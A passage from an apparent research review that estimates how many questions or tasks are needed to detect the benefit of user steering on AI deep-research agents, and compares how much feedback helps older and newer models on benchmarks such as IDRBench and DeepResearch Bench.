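The number of questions needed depends on how much the effect of steering varies between questions. IDRBench's margin of error gives a rough estimate of this variation. Its interval of 5.09 to 7.82 points extends 1.365 points on either side of the middle. Dividing 1.365 by 1.96, the usual multiplier for a 95 percent interval, gives a standard error of 0.70. Multiplying that by the square root of 100, the number of tasks, gives a standard deviation of about 7 points.

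For an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect, the number of questions is:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × spread / effect)²

With a spread of 7 and an effect of 3 points, n = (2.8 × 7 / 3)² = 42.7, or 43 questions.

| True effect of steering | Questions needed if the spread is 7 | Questions needed if the spread is 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 11 | 43 |
| 3 points | 43 | 171 |
| 2 points | 97 | 385 |

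The larger spread is safer for planning a test of one agent, because the figure of 7 comes from averaging seven models on each task, which smooths out some of the variation. Qwen's score rose by 5.71 points on average but fell by more than half a point on 31 of 100 tasks. If its changes followed a bell curve, their spread would have to be about 12.5 points. The same calculation for Gemini gives about 9.

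IDRBench's test of human answers was therefore far too small to compare people with the simulated user. Even with a spread of 7, confirming the 1.66-point difference between them would take about 140 tasks.

Ratings by the people who asked the questions would have their own scale and spread, so researchers should run a pilot with perhaps 20 people before choosing a sample size. Several questions from one person provide less information than the same number from different people, because a generous grader tends to rate every answer generously.

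### Old models and new ones

Both main experiments used models that are now old. SteER and the open-source agents it was compared with ran on GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and the OpenAI agent in the comparison used o4-mini. IDRBench's seven models all date from 2025. Feng and colleagues tried newer Gemini 3 models, but these didn't work reliably with the rest of their system.

Research agents have improved since then but still need help. On DeepResearch Bench, the source of IDRBench's tasks, Google's agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49.98, while a leading entry in September 2026 scored 54.32, according to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*. *DRBench Pro* (2026) tests agents on professional research without giving them feedback. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, covered only 57 percent of the expected material, and OpenAI's older o3 Deep Research averaged about 49 percent. An individual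 user might not want all of that material, however.

No one appears to have repeated SteER's or IDRBench's experiments with the leading models of late 2026. The nearest evidence on feedback comes from Sabharwal and colleagues, who tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model. It gained fewer points from the first round of advice than the older models did, but it had also started with the highest score.

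It is fairer to compare how much of the gap to a perfect score feedback closed. The first round of advice closed 25 percent of the gap for GPT-4.1-mini, 21 percent for GPT-4.1 and 19 percent for DeepSeek. In IDRBench, questions closed between 14 and 25 percent, with GPT-5.1 at the bottom of that range. The calculation assumes that a perfect score is possible, which may not be true when the target is one particular report. Still, it suggests that steering will keep helping better models, but by fewer points. A model that scored 85 without feedback and closed a fifth of the gap would gain 3 points, and a test of a single agent might need 171 questions to detect that.
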